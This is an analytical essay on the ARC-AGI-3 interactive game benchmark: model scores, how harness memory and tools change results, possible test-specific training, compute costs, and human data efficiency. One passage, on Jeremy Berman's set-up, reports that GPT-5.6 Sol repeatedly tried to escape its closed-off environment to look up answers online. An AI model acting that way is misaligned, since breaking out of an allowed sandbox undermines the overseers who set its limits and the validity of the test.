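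Models sometimes won a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 moves on the false assumption that a click teleported its character. The game was about matching shapes and pushing them, but the first level could be won without knowing this. On the second level, the model kept clicking on targets to fill them and never recovered.

The two models tended to fail differently. Opus 4.7 settled quickly on a theory and stuck to it even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 was more likely to mention the right idea but less likely to act on it. In a game about mirrored movement, it identified the mirroring, then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. ARC Prize's Greg Kamradt described Opus as compressing its observations into a wrong theory and GPT-5.5 as barely compressing them at all.

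The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* expected the analysis to encourage critics who regard language models as sophisticated pattern matchers. That was a fair reading in May, but some of the trouble came from ARC Prize's testing software. OpenAI later found that it discarded a model's private reasoning after every move and eventually dropped its oldest moves too. A model that has lost its reasons for rejecting a theory, such as that the game is Tetris, may reconsider it, which could explain some of GPT-5.5's wandering between theories. This explains Opus 4.7's mistake in ka59 less convincingly, because the model remembered its theory and the theory was wrong. GPT-5.5 also didn't return its reasoning in the official runs, so ARC Prize analysed it in a separate mode that asked for more explicit descriptions. Those runs may not reflect exactly how it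 played for its score.

### From July to November

A harness is the software around a model that passes it observations and stores its memory. ARC Prize's standard harness keeps only the notes a model writes for itself. In September, ARC Prize also began reporting scores with a "provider adapter", which keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarises long histories. The table combines figures from ARC Prize and Faisal.

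| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.95% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.46% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.72% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

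Opus 5 was the first model to get far beyond the tutorials. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) records that it completed five public games that no model had beaten. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, it also rewrote the games in algebra and worked out equations for reflections, which ARC Prize's researchers hadn't seen earlier models do.

ARC Prize found GPT-6 Astra's notes more precise and compact than those of other models, and described them as a shorthand that Astra made up as it played. In one game it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for changing the lengths of two moving parts, which it identified by their colour numbers. In another it wrote "P=(24,20), empty, facing west", meaning that the player was at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west.

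GPT-5.5 had lacked such notes, a short description of the game that the model could act on. But the notes were probably not the main reason for the near-perfect score. Astra scored 62.7% under the standard harness, where a model can carry forward only its own notes, and did much better when it could also keep its hidden reasoning.

In the adapter run where Astra beat the human baseline on 96% of levels, it used 51.7% fewer moves per level on average. The score doesn't reflect most of that lead because it gives no extra credit beyond a ratio of 1.15.

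By the test's own measure, then, Astra learns these games from less experience than the typical person who finishes them. But the measure counts only moves, and a model can think before each move for as long as its developer allows. ARC Prize paid its human players a bonus for each game they finished, and nothing extra for finishing in few moves. Someone who isn't sure what a key does will usually press it, since that is quicker than working it out. The players therefore made some moves instead of thinking the problem through, and people who tried to save moves might come closer to Astra.

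### Understanding a game or failing at it

Before the launch, ARC Prize expected AI to remain less action-efficient than people, with even models that could finish a game needing far more exploration. This is still true of programs that search by brute force, but ARC Prize now sees a "more binary-like pattern" in the leading models. Once a model understands a game's mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. Opus 5 fits this pattern, since it matched or beat the human level on four of the five public games it was first to finish.

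The rules of the test slightly exaggerate how often models fail outright. A model that would have solved a level in six times the human number of moves is stopped before it finishes, so it appears to have failed completely. The levels also come in a fixed order, so one misunderstanding can keep a model from reaching any of the later ones. But a model that regularly needed two or three times as many moves as people would still be visible in the results, and the leading models mostly don't play like that.

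The runs from May suggest why. Opus 4.7 needed only six moves in cd82 to find out what the important keys did. It had more trouble seeing how the pieces fitted together, and extra moves did little to help with that. If most of the games are like this, exploration was never the main obstacle for large models.

That makes the score less informative about learning efficiency than its designers intended. ARC Prize argues that Astra's results justify counting moves instead of just checking whether a model finished. Counting moves is useful for excluding brute-force search. But if models either understand a game and play it at human speed or don't finish at all, checking which levels they finish would rank them in nearly the same order. A score of 30% would then mean roughly that a model understood a third of what it was tested on, and would be little evidence of how quickly it learned that third.

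### What a jump within months is evidence of

Scores rose from 7.78% to 99.95% in eight weeks, which makes the change look more abrupt than it was. The rise looks like the result of one important improvement, which on the compact-capacity view could raise performance on every unfamiliar task at once.

One reason is that the two figures come from different harnesses. OpenAI's score still rose from 7.78% to 62.7% under the standard harness alone. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games also rose, from 13.3% to 38.3%, when OpenAI let it keep its reasoning. Those games are easier than the hidden ones, but the model evidently had some of the ability in July. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, got even higher scores from that month's models by making them write each game's rules as a program and test it against their observations.

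The scoring also turns steady progress into a sudden rise. Suppose a player has the same chance of solving each level it reaches, solves them at human speed, and drops out at its first failure. The average score on a five-level game would be:

| Chance of solving each level | Average score |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8% |
| 40% | 7% |
| 70% | 30% |
| 90% | 69% |
| 99% | 96% |

Real levels vary in difficulty, so this is only an illustration, but its scores are close to several real scores under the standard harness. A model that went from 10% to 40% per level would have improved greatly, but its score would have stayed near the bottom of the chart. Another improvement of the same size would look like a breakthrough. Hanson, who expects progress to come from many modest advances, could accept scores like these fairly easily.

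The other explanation is that Astra had practice on similar games. Developers had known the format since the 2025 preview, more than a year before Astra, and OpenAI published its study of the games five weeks before Astra's result. ARC Prize wants its official scores to reflect systems that nobody has specially prepared for the test, and it lists training on large numbers of synthetic lookalike games as one kind of preparation to exclude. It can enforce this for a harness, whose code it controls, but it can't see what a company trained its model on.

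The most direct evidence comes from Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games that Guanghan Ning built. The Decoder reports that Opus 5 scored 43.4 on it, statistically tied with Fable 5 and Kimi K3, and that its gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thought training on one genre of game would produce this pattern, though his test can't identify the training data.

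Kamradt replied that one bad result on an unusual game might be a fluke, since Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite trailing far behind overall. He has a point about the single game, but the difference between the two tests is harder to dismiss. Ning stood by that difference even after clarifying that Opus 5 had improved on Witness more generally. The steep part of ARC-AGI-3's scoring could account for some of it, even if Opus 5 had no special training.

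Models also show small signs of improvement outside this format. derekjames, in *[SOLVED!] My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5*, reports that Opus 5 finished a private text adventure that no earlier model had finished, although the author had adjusted the harness the night before. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol beat a daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2 in the same month that the model scored 7.78% here. The card game was released after the model's training data ended, but it is a sequel to a popular game, so much of it would have been familiar.

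If practice explains the rise, the models didn't simply memorize games, because Astra solved nearly all of the hidden games, which share few mechanics with the public ones. Practice could explain the rise even if no hidden games leaked, since Tufa Labs' competition entry also did well, and its hidden games never pass through a company's servers. As with grid puzzles, practice on enough varied games may have taught the models a procedure that works on new games of the same kind. That procedure would include the exploration habits that the designers' novelty check can't detect.

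This would fit the accumulated-skill view better than the compact one. The uneven performance of other models also fits it better. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% and 72.44%. Evidently, two models can be about equally good at inferring rules from grids but differ greatly in how well they discover rules by acting. A difference in harness may explain part of that gap, but probably not most of it.

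There is no result like Ning's yet for Astra and its successors. If they do as well on unfamiliar games in formats nobody had announced, the case that special practice explains their scores becomes much weaker, and the compact-capacity view gains some support. Three companies reached at least 97% within ten weeks of each other, which could mean that they all made general progress or all prepared for the same well-known test.

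### After a perfect score

In September, ARC Prize called Astra a step change and meaningful progress towards generalization, but repeated its statement from the launch that a full score would not be "proof of achieving AGI". Its definition of AGI covers any skill a human can acquire. These games cover a narrow range of skills. They have fixed rules, no element of chance, and a definite goal to find, and often none of this is true of real work.

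The caution is reasonable, and ARC Prize deserves credit for giving it before any model had done well. But if a score of 100% on these games doesn't establish general intelligence, then an earlier score of 0.5% was not very good evidence that the models lacked it, particularly when the harness was discarding their reasoning.

Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. It will test what ARC Prize calls the invention gap, using tasks that require new ideas instead of applying known ones. This differs considerably from the 2019 definition. A player of ARC-AGI-3 has to discover rules that a designer wrote, so ARC Prize can check the answer and count the moves. An invention has no predetermined answer, and people differ so much in how often they invent anything that a median human baseline might not be very informative.

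ARC Prize will also have to find tasks for ARC-AGI-4 where a gap remains between people and models. It points to AI proofs in 2026 of the Riemann hypothesis and of a result on the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. It attributes these proofs to the same abilities that ARC-AGI-3 tests, applied to problems that people had already stated formally. One place to look for a gap is therefore in choosing which problems to work on. ARC Prize designs each new test around what current models can't do, so low scores at the launch of ARC-AGI-4 would be unsurprising whichever view of intelligence is right.

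## One model under different conditions: memory, tools and instructions

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the semi-private games with the standard harness, which keeps only the model's notes, and 99.9% with the provider adapter, which also keeps its hidden reasoning. The model had the same weights both times, so extra practice on similar games can't explain the difference. Comparisons between two models rarely allow that conclusion, because the models nearly always differ in training too. Testing one model under different conditions shows how much its score depends on the memory, tools and instructions it is given.

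### Notes and hidden reasoning

The notes are the model's visible replies, which the standard harness passes on from turn to turn. If a model works out that a block moves only while a switch is on but doesn't put this in its reply, it may have to work it out again on the next turn. The launch prompt in *ARC-AGI-3* said that the model's entire reply would carry over, but not that everything else would be lost.

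ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it replies.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

More thinking generally helped in the standard harness, but made almost no difference with the adapter. The adapter scores are so close to the maximum that they couldn't have risen much. ARC Prize also publishes single runs rather than averages, so the differences among them mean little.

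The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra with reasoning off in the adapter beat Astra at maximum reasoning in the standard harness by 34 points. This counts against the idea that the whole gain comes from keeping hidden reasoning. With reasoning off, there should have been none to keep, yet the adapter still raised the score by about 61 points. Unless that setting leaves some hidden reasoning on, most of the gain must have come from how the adapter handles the rest of the history.

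It is also odd that Astra did worse at low effort than with no reasoning in the standard harness. This may be because a model with reasoning off has to do its working in the visible reply, which the harness keeps, while at low effort it does some of it in reasoning that the harness discards. This is a guess about a single run, but if it is right, the standard score partly measures how much a model happens to write in its replies.

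Faisal's December figures show similar gaps for later models, about 30 points for GPT-6.2 Astra and 48 for Gemini 4 Argon. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness at 81.2%, while GPT-6.2 was the first model to reach 100% with an adapter. The choice of harness therefore affects both each model's score and which model looks best.

Comparing scores from different harnesses can also exaggerate progress. The Next Web says that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness.

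### OpenAI's two settings

OpenAI began looking into the harness in July because it was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol scored so low on small two-dimensional games. The model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing mathematical problem, and finished the video game Pokémon FireRed.

Sol lost its reasoning after every move, and it also lost its oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. A 64-by-64 grid takes at least 4,096 characters, so the conversation could hold at most 42 grids. On a long level, a model could lose the record of its first experiments before it finished.

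OpenAI changed two settings. One kept Sol's reasoning between moves. Sol could build on that reasoning, so it needed less new reasoning for each move, and it followed more coherent strategies. The other, called compaction, summarised the old history instead of deleting it. Together, the changes nearly tripled Sol's score on the public games and cut its output to about a sixth. Sol finished all six levels of one game in which no model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

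OpenAI has a commercial interest in this account because it sells the interface it recommends. But ARC Prize's later tests of Astra are consistent with the account.

According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it uses one standard approach, without provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. The two sides also disagreed about whether ARC Prize had used an older type of interface that lacked some features. Using the same procedure for every model can still treat them unequally if it removes more memory from some than from others.

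### A complete record

Other researchers have given models much more than their own past reasoning. Before the launch, ARC Prize hired teams to build general harnesses using three public games, then tested them on the full public set. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87. On another game, BP35, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness.

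*ARC-AGI-3* concludes from this that models could perceive the games well enough to play them, and the 97.1% is good evidence of that, at least for TR87. The paper also concludes that a harness's gains on games its builders have seen don't carry over to unseen ones. This example doesn't support that, because the Duke harness helped enormously on TR87 and not at all on BP35, and neither was among the three games the teams had to work with. The paper reports that results differed sharply between seen and unseen games, but it doesn't give the scores.

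The Duke team has since published a more controlled comparison, *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026). They started with a coding agent, a model that can read and write files and run programs, and added a log that records every move, the resulting grid and the model's summary of its plan. The model searches this log with code, which lets it find, for example, every move that changed the score. In one game, Fable 5 wrote a program that replayed the logged moves through its own simulation of the game, compared the predicted grids with the real ones, and used the mismatches to correct a rule.

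The log raised scores on the public games by 18 points on average across three models. The agents without it could already save notes and grids in files, so the benefit came from having a complete record, not just from having some memory. Extra tools for taking notes added little. The log helped most clearly in games where the current grid doesn't show everything the player needs to know, as one would expect if memory was the reason.

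The developer Jeremy Berman tried something similar in August. 新智元's *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026) reports that he gave Claude Opus 5 an ordinary coding environment, a command for making moves and a file recording what had happened so far. He wrote no code specifically for ARC. Opus 5 scored 96.2% on the public games, while its official score on the semi-private games was 30.2%.

Opus 5 wrote 269 programs, about 12,700 lines in all, without being told to write tools. It wrote a program to read the grid in every game, search functions in 23 of the 25, and working simulators of nine. It started each game from scratch. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.7% in the same set-up and used about three times as many moves as Opus 5. In seven of its 25 sessions, Sol also tried to escape the closed-off environment to look for answers online, which Opus 5 never did.

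These scores aren't directly comparable with the official ones because the games differ. ARC Prize describes the semi-private games as harder in its launch paper, but the public games as harder in its current testing policy. GPT-5.6's official scores, 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, fit the launch paper better.

### Instructions on how to think

Schema, the harness built by Zeng and colleagues, goes further by prescribing a method. The model has to decide what the objects in a game are, then write a function that takes a grid and an action and predicts the next grid. It tests the function against the moves it has already made and revises it where its predictions fail. It can then use the function to search for a winning sequence before making any more moves in the game.

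With Schema, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, and a combination of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 scored 98.98%. Whenever the first run of a game scored below 80, the researchers ran it again with the second model, or with Sol at a higher reasoning setting, and kept the better score. This can inflate results considerably. For example, a system that played a game perfectly 70% of the time and otherwise scored zero would average 70% with one try, but 91% with a second try after each failure. People in ARC Prize's tests had only one attempt at each game.

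Fox and colleagues give a better idea of how much the instructions add. Their prompt is about 30 lines long. WorldModeler, another harness, has a prompt of about 600 lines that tells the model to build and update a simulator. GPT-5.5 averaged 41.2% with the short prompt and scored 45.1% with WorldModeler. Opus 4.6 scored 42.4% with the short prompt and 39.0% with Arcgentica, a harness in which one agent directs four specialised ones. Scores vary a lot between runs, so neither difference is strong evidence that one harness is better.

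The harnesses also differ in several ways at once. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, WorldModeler's developer, Rodionov (2026), acknowledges that because his earlier agent combined simulation, simplification and checking, it was unclear which of them accounted for its performance. To find out, he built four versions that add these features in stages.

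### What help is fair

ARC Prize withholds help because it thinks a generally intelligent system should be able to approach a new task without it. The people it tested had no briefing and no external tools. If a developer supplies a strategy, the score partly measures the developer's intelligence. ARC Prize therefore thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the standard harness.

This is a good reason to exclude hand-written strategies, but not to take away memory. The people in the testing centre remembered their thoughts from one move to the next, so on memory the adapter is closer to their conditions than the standard harness is. Someone who could remember only what she had written down would be at a severe disadvantage, and few people would take her score as a measure of how fast she normally learns. OpenAI also says it trains and deploys its models with their reasoning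 retained, so the standard harness tests them under unusual conditions.

ARC Prize could answer that deciding what to remember is part of learning. Fable 5.2's 81.2% shows that a model can score high with only its notes. But a low score in the standard harness could mean either that the model never understood the game or that it understood the game and failed to write down the important part.

Coding tools are harder to justify in a comparison with people. ARC Prize notes that its human players had no code interpreter or scratch pad, so a score with PRO-LONG reflects both the model and its tools. A complete log is also far more accurate than human memory, and a model with a working simulator can try thousands of moves in it without their counting against its score.

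Noqta reports that Chollet distinguishes harnesses made specifically to solve the benchmark from general settings that any user can turn on. Retained reasoning and compaction clearly belong with the general settings. Chollet's formula suggests judging less clear cases by how much of the solution the help contains before play begins. An empty log contains none, while advice to write the rules as a program and test them contains a little and would be useful in many games with fixed rules. A hint that the picture in the corner is the target contains a lot, but only for games that work that way.

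Builders can also test an aid on a very different task. Fox and colleagues gave agents their log in NetHack, a long and difficult dungeon game, and let them keep it between attempts. Agents with the log scored up to 2.2 times as high as the same agents without it. This suggests the log is a general aid, although the models probably already knew NetHack's conventions.

Models may later do unaided what they now need help to do. *ARC-AGI-3* predicted that the most general ideas from harnesses would become part of the models themselves, in the same way that step-by-step reasoning began as a way of prompting GPT-3 and was later built into OpenAI's o1. Opus 5's behaviour in Berman's test fits that prediction. It built simulators for some games without being told to, whereas Schema and WorldModeler have to tell a model to do so.

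### The model or the whole system

No fixed share of a score belongs to the model, because the effects of the model and the harness depend on each other. Changing the harness around Astra moved its score by 37 points, though reasoning was set to maximum in one harness and high in the other. Changing the model in Berman's set-up moved the score by more than 22 points. A log, for example, helps only if the harness has kept the evidence and the model can interpret it.

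Chollet's definition applies to a whole system, including whatever it uses to store what it learns. Astra with the adapter and Astra without it are therefore different systems, and the one that forgets is less efficient because it has to relearn some things. Both scores can be correct, but the lower one does not measure the limit of what the weights can do.

It still makes sense to ask what the harness contributes. A log stores observations but doesn't infer rules from them, so when adding one raises a score, the ability to infer the rules must come mostly from the model. A detailed strategy can supply some of that ability. The large gains from memory alone therefore suggest that the early scores underestimated the models' ability to learn. They also weaken any argument for the compact-capacity view that relies on those scores to show that language models lack a general core.

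These results don't show what the capacity consists of. When Opus 5 writes a parser or a search function for a new game, it is reusing programming skills from its training, much as the accumulated-skill view would predict. A defender of the compact view could say that the general ability is knowing which program an unfamiliar game needs. But programming tools can't be essential, because Astra reached 99.9% through the adapter, where ARC Prize gave it no way to run code.

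## Cost accounts: computation, search and a lifetime of data

Chollet's formula counts a system's priors and experience but not its computation. If two systems start with the same knowledge and learn a puzzle's rule from the same three examples, they get the same score, even if one finds the rule almost at once and the other tries 100 million rules first. In 2019 Chollet listed computation, time, energy and risk as factors that an evaluator might add to the formula, but he thought measuring information was most useful for guiding AI research at the time. The omission became harder to ignore five years later, when OpenAI's o3 preview used thousands of dollars' worth of computation on single puzzles.

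### How search replaces data

A solver that can check its answers doesn't strictly need to learn anything. It can run every possible program, giving more time to the short ones, until one passes the check. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, start from a limit that Leonid Levin and Ray Solomonoff established for this kind of search:

search time ≤ 2^L × running time of the best program

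Here L is the length in bits of the best program for the task. The four-step rule in the earlier example, with each step chosen from 100 grid operations, is about 27 bits long, so finding it could take over 100 million times as long as applying it. The thirty-step version is 199 bits long, so finding it could take roughly 10^60 times as long.

Experience shortens the search. If a solver has learned from earlier puzzles which operations tend to go together, it might specify the four-step rule in 17 bits instead of 27, which would make the search about 1,000 times shorter. Achille and Soatto prove a general version of this, in which each bit of information that past data share with the solution can halve the search time. Computation can therefore make up for a few bits of missing knowledge, but the search time doubles with each missing bit, so making up for a hundred is infeasible.

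With unlimited time, though, a solver needs no learning. Achille and Soatto call such solvers savants, because they find right answers by brute force without acquiring strategies that transfer to other tasks. The two researchers prefer to measure success per unit of time or computation. Their theory assumes that answers can be checked reliably. A grid puzzle doesn't quite allow this, because a rule can fit every example and still be wrong about the test grid.

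Another of their results is that the complexity of the process that generates the tasks limits how much past data can speed up a solver. If a short program generated all the tasks, learning would eventually stop helping, but reasoning models have kept improving. That seems to favour the accumulated-skill view, on which there is always more worth learning. The evidence is weak, because even a 1,000-bit generating program would allow learning to halve the search 1,000 times, far more than any model has needed so far.

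### Charging for running time

Levin also proposed a measure of complexity, written Kt, that includes running time:

Kt = program length in bits + log₂(number of steps)

Levin's measure adds a program's length in bits to the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps it runs. A 20-bit program that runs for about a trillion steps (2^40) scores 60, while a 40-bit program that runs for about a thousand (2^10) scores 50. The longer program therefore scores lower, although it would score higher on Chollet's measure, which counts only length. Levin's measure uses a logarithm because finding a program of L bits that takes S steps means trying about 2^L programs for S steps each, and the logarithm of that total is L + log₂ S.

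*Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015) uses this total to define how difficult a task is to learn. Kt is computable, unlike the terms in Chollet's formula. *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests* (2014) gives computability as an advantage of using Kt in the C-test, an intelligence test made of letter series.

Because Kt includes only the logarithm of computation, however, large increases in computation raise it very little. Raising o3 from six attempts per puzzle to 1,024 multiplied the computation and the electricity bill by about 172, but added only 7.4 to Kt.

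Hernández-Orallo also shows that the average computation per trial depends on how often a system does the task. A program that tries every possible method and then sticks with the best one is very inefficient if it does the task only once. Over endless repetitions, the initial search adds almost nothing to the average, so the program looks efficient. He therefore suggests fixing a finite number of trials. Pretraining raises the same problem, because the share of its computation assigned to each puzzle depends on how many other uses the model has.

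### The price of a puzzle

ARC Prize has more than once revised its estimate of what the o3 preview cost. Companies charge for a model's output by the token, a word or fragment of a word, and OpenAI had not set a price for o3. Rolf Pfister and Hansueli Jud record the first estimates in *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*. The higher figures from spring 2025 come from Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* and Gülen's *OpenAI's o3 costs way, way more than you think* (2025). The latest figures come from ARC Prize itself.

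| Estimate | Six attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| First estimates | $20 per puzzle | $3,460 per puzzle |
| Spring 2025, at the prices of OpenAI's o1-pro | About $200 | About $30,000 |
| December 2025, at the prices of o3-pro | $26 | $4,560 |

The computation stayed the same, at about 335,000 tokens per puzzle with six attempts and 57 million with 1,024. Only the assumed price changed, so dollar cost is a rough guide to how much computation a system used. ARC Prize's table still mixes price lists, and gives $167 per public puzzle with six attempts when the tokens used would cost about $22. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per puzzle.

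Costs on ARC-AGI-2 vary just as widely. The released o3, at its medium setting, scored 2.9% and cost $2.52 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize. Chollet and colleagues report that Poetiq's software raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% but increased its cost 38-fold, from $0.81 to $31 per puzzle. NVARC scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle, not counting training.

In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues thought that a high score on these puzzles was now mostly a matter of engineering, but that achieving one efficiently still needed "fundamental science and new ideas". By December Yi-Chia Chen had scored 91.25% within the competition's limits on computing, so either researchers had found the new ideas within the year or engineering was enough.

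More computation doesn't always mean more search. The cost of running a model depends partly on how long the developer lets it keep checking its work. On puzzles that the released o3 answered at both its medium and high settings, it used more tokens at the high setting to reach the same answers. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000.

### The price of a game

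The ARC-AGI-3 score counts moves, not thinking, but ARC Prize also publishes the cost of each run. GPT-6 Astra's runs through the semi-private games cost between $17,332 and $49,791, or about $315 to $905 for each of the 55 games. The run that scored 99.9% cost $342 per game.

Astra cost less to run at maximum reasoning effort than with reasoning off. The cost per run fell from $23,457 to $17,332 with the provider adapter, and from $49,791 to $26,098 with the standard harness. A model that reasons too little probably makes more unnecessary moves, each of which requires processing the game again. The adapter's memory also saved computation. On games that Astra solved in both harnesses at the same effort, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter.

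People received $115 for a 90-minute session in which they tried about nine games, or $12.78 per game, plus $5 for each game they finished. They finished only 42% of their plays of the public games, so each finished game cost about $35. Astra is then roughly ten times as expensive as a person, rather than the 27 times implied by the cost per attempt. The real ratio may be lower still because the semi-private games are harder.

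Most of the fee compensated people for their time, so ARC Prize also estimated the energy their brains used. A brain running at 20 watts for 90 minutes uses 0.03 kilowatt-hours. At $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, that is 0.6 cents per session, or 0.067 cents per game. Astra's price also covers hardware, staff and any profit, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Even if electricity made up only 1% of Astra's $342, though, that electricity would cost about 5,000 times as much as the brain's energy for one game.

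Some of that difference comes from the hardware. The same learning procedure would use less energy on a more efficient chip, so the brain's low energy use isn't direct evidence that people have a better way of learning.

### Whether o3 only guessed

Pfister and Jud argue that o3 scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 by trying huge numbers of combinations, which they don't consider intelligence. In their view, this is possible because a small, fixed set of operations can describe every puzzle's rule, and because the solver can test any rule on the example pairs as often as needed before it answers. The fixed set of operations means the solver never has to work out how to represent the problem.

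Few real problems are like this. Someone who presses the wrong buttons on a coffee machine spoils the drink, and a driver can't try a hundred ways of taking a corner. A robot can rehearse in a simulation, but Pfister and Jud say this works only if someone already understands the conditions well enough to simulate them. They would rather test systems in several unfamiliar simulated worlds, such as a gas planet in a four-dimensional universe, and count training time as well.

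They are right that the puzzles allow trials without penalty. But people also solve them by making guesses and rejecting those that don't fit, so trial and error can't disqualify o3. The number of trials matters more, and o3 made far fewer than a blind search would. It scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle. If it considered a new rule every 100 tokens, it tried about 3,400 rules per puzzle across those attempts. A blind search for the four-step rule might need 100 million trials. On these assumptions, something had narrowed o3's search by a factor of about 30,000, or about 15 bits in Achille and Soatto's terms.

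Chollet had already made a similar point. He accepted that o3 searched through an enormous number of paths, but said that giving GPT-4 more computation would not have produced the same scores. He also pointed out that o3 wrote its candidate rules in ordinary language, which a computer can't run on the examples as it would a program. Another model has to judge the rules, and it can be wrong. Testing a rule was therefore less reliable for o3 than Pfister and Jud assume.

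Part of Pfister and Jud's objection doesn't apply to these games, because every trial uses up a move. Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on nearly every level. When ARC Prize gave Astra a place to run code, it wrote a maze solver for one game, added rules for combat and moving guards, and checked its predictions against what happened. So a system can sometimes build a simulation of a world it has only just encountered, contrary to what Pfister and Jud say. Their point about irreversible mistakes still stands, because the worst outcome in these games is losing a level.

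Pfister and Jud could accept all this and say that knowledge from training narrowed o3's search, and that their definition of intelligence excludes such knowledge. The disagreement would then be about what o3 had learned before the test.

### Words heard and words read

Language is the easiest part of a lifetime's learning to count. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, estimates that children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month. Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) give the figure for recent models in *Baby Scale*.

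| Learner | Words or tokens |
|---|---|
| Child of five | 6 million to 60 million |
| Person of 20 who reads a lot | Up to about 400 million |
| GPT-3 | 500 billion |
| Recent large models | 1 trillion to 10 trillion |

GPT-3 was trained on over 1,000 times as much language as the reader has taken in. According to *Brains over Bots*, from the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, a person learning at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years to learn a language.

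Frank suggests several reasons for the gap. Children also see, touch and hear the things that people talk about, and adults respond to what children say. Researchers may test children on easier tasks. For a grid puzzle or a game, years of handling objects are probably more relevant than any number of words, so these totals leave out much of what a person brings to ARC.

In BabyLM, a yearly contest that began in 2023, researchers train language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller category. Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, which covers the first round, that large models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times more data than people and still do worse on many tests. In 2024 the organisers found that models improved when trained more times on the same text, which is another case of computation replacing data. They limited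 this repetition in 2025, as Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*. New architectures and training methods did best that year, so better design can somewhat reduce the amount of data a model needs.

But the same report says that 100 million words are too few for robust in-context learning, the ability that most resembles a person's quick grasp of a new task. The 2025 round also let some entrants learn from a larger language model. The word limit included the text the larger model supplied but not the text it had been trained on. *BabyLM Turns 4* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announces the fourth round, which adds a multilingual category.

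Feng and colleagues used recordings from head cameras worn by children in 20 English-speaking families. They trained a small GPT-2 on all the transcripts, about 2.8 million tokens. The model chose the grammatical sentence from a pair 67% of the time but did no better than chance on questions about the world. The recordings captured only part of what the children heard, so this result doesn't show how much a model could learn from all the speech a child hears while growing up.

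Children also get better at learning as they get older. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may say "ibex" the day after hearing it at the zoo. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, analysed vocabulary checklists that parents of 1,841 children filled in repeatedly. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to age raised to a power, κ (kappa). If every hour of speech were equally useful, κ would be 1, and doubling a child's age would double the odds. The estimates of κ ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. At 10.6, doubling the age multiplies the odds by about 1,500.

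The same measure stayed near 1 for GPT-2 models trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children. The accumulated-skill view predicts the acceleration seen in children, since known words help a child work out new ones. But the models also accumulated words and didn't speed up, so accumulating words isn't enough to speed up every kind of learner. Children's memory and processing speed also improve as they mature, and the checklists record what children say, which depends partly on how well they can speak. Frank's data can't separate these causes.

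### Evolution's share

Frank's first explanation for the gap is evolution, which shaped the brain before any child heard a word. If a model's pretraining counts against it, it seems fair to count evolution against people too. Hernández-Orallo's definition of difficulty would allow this because it covers any kind of search. He follows Alan Turing in including evolutionary and cultural search as well as intellectual search.

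How much evolution adds to a person's total depends on what the evaluator counts. Everything a person inherits biologically comes through the genome, which has about 3 billion base pairs and holds at most 750 megabytes. A language model with 27 billion weights, at the usual 16 bits each, takes up 54 gigabytes. Chollet's formula counts bits of relevant knowledge, however long it took to find them, so evolution can't add very much. If the evaluator counts computation instead, evolution adds a lot, because its search ran through countless animals over hundreds of millions of years.

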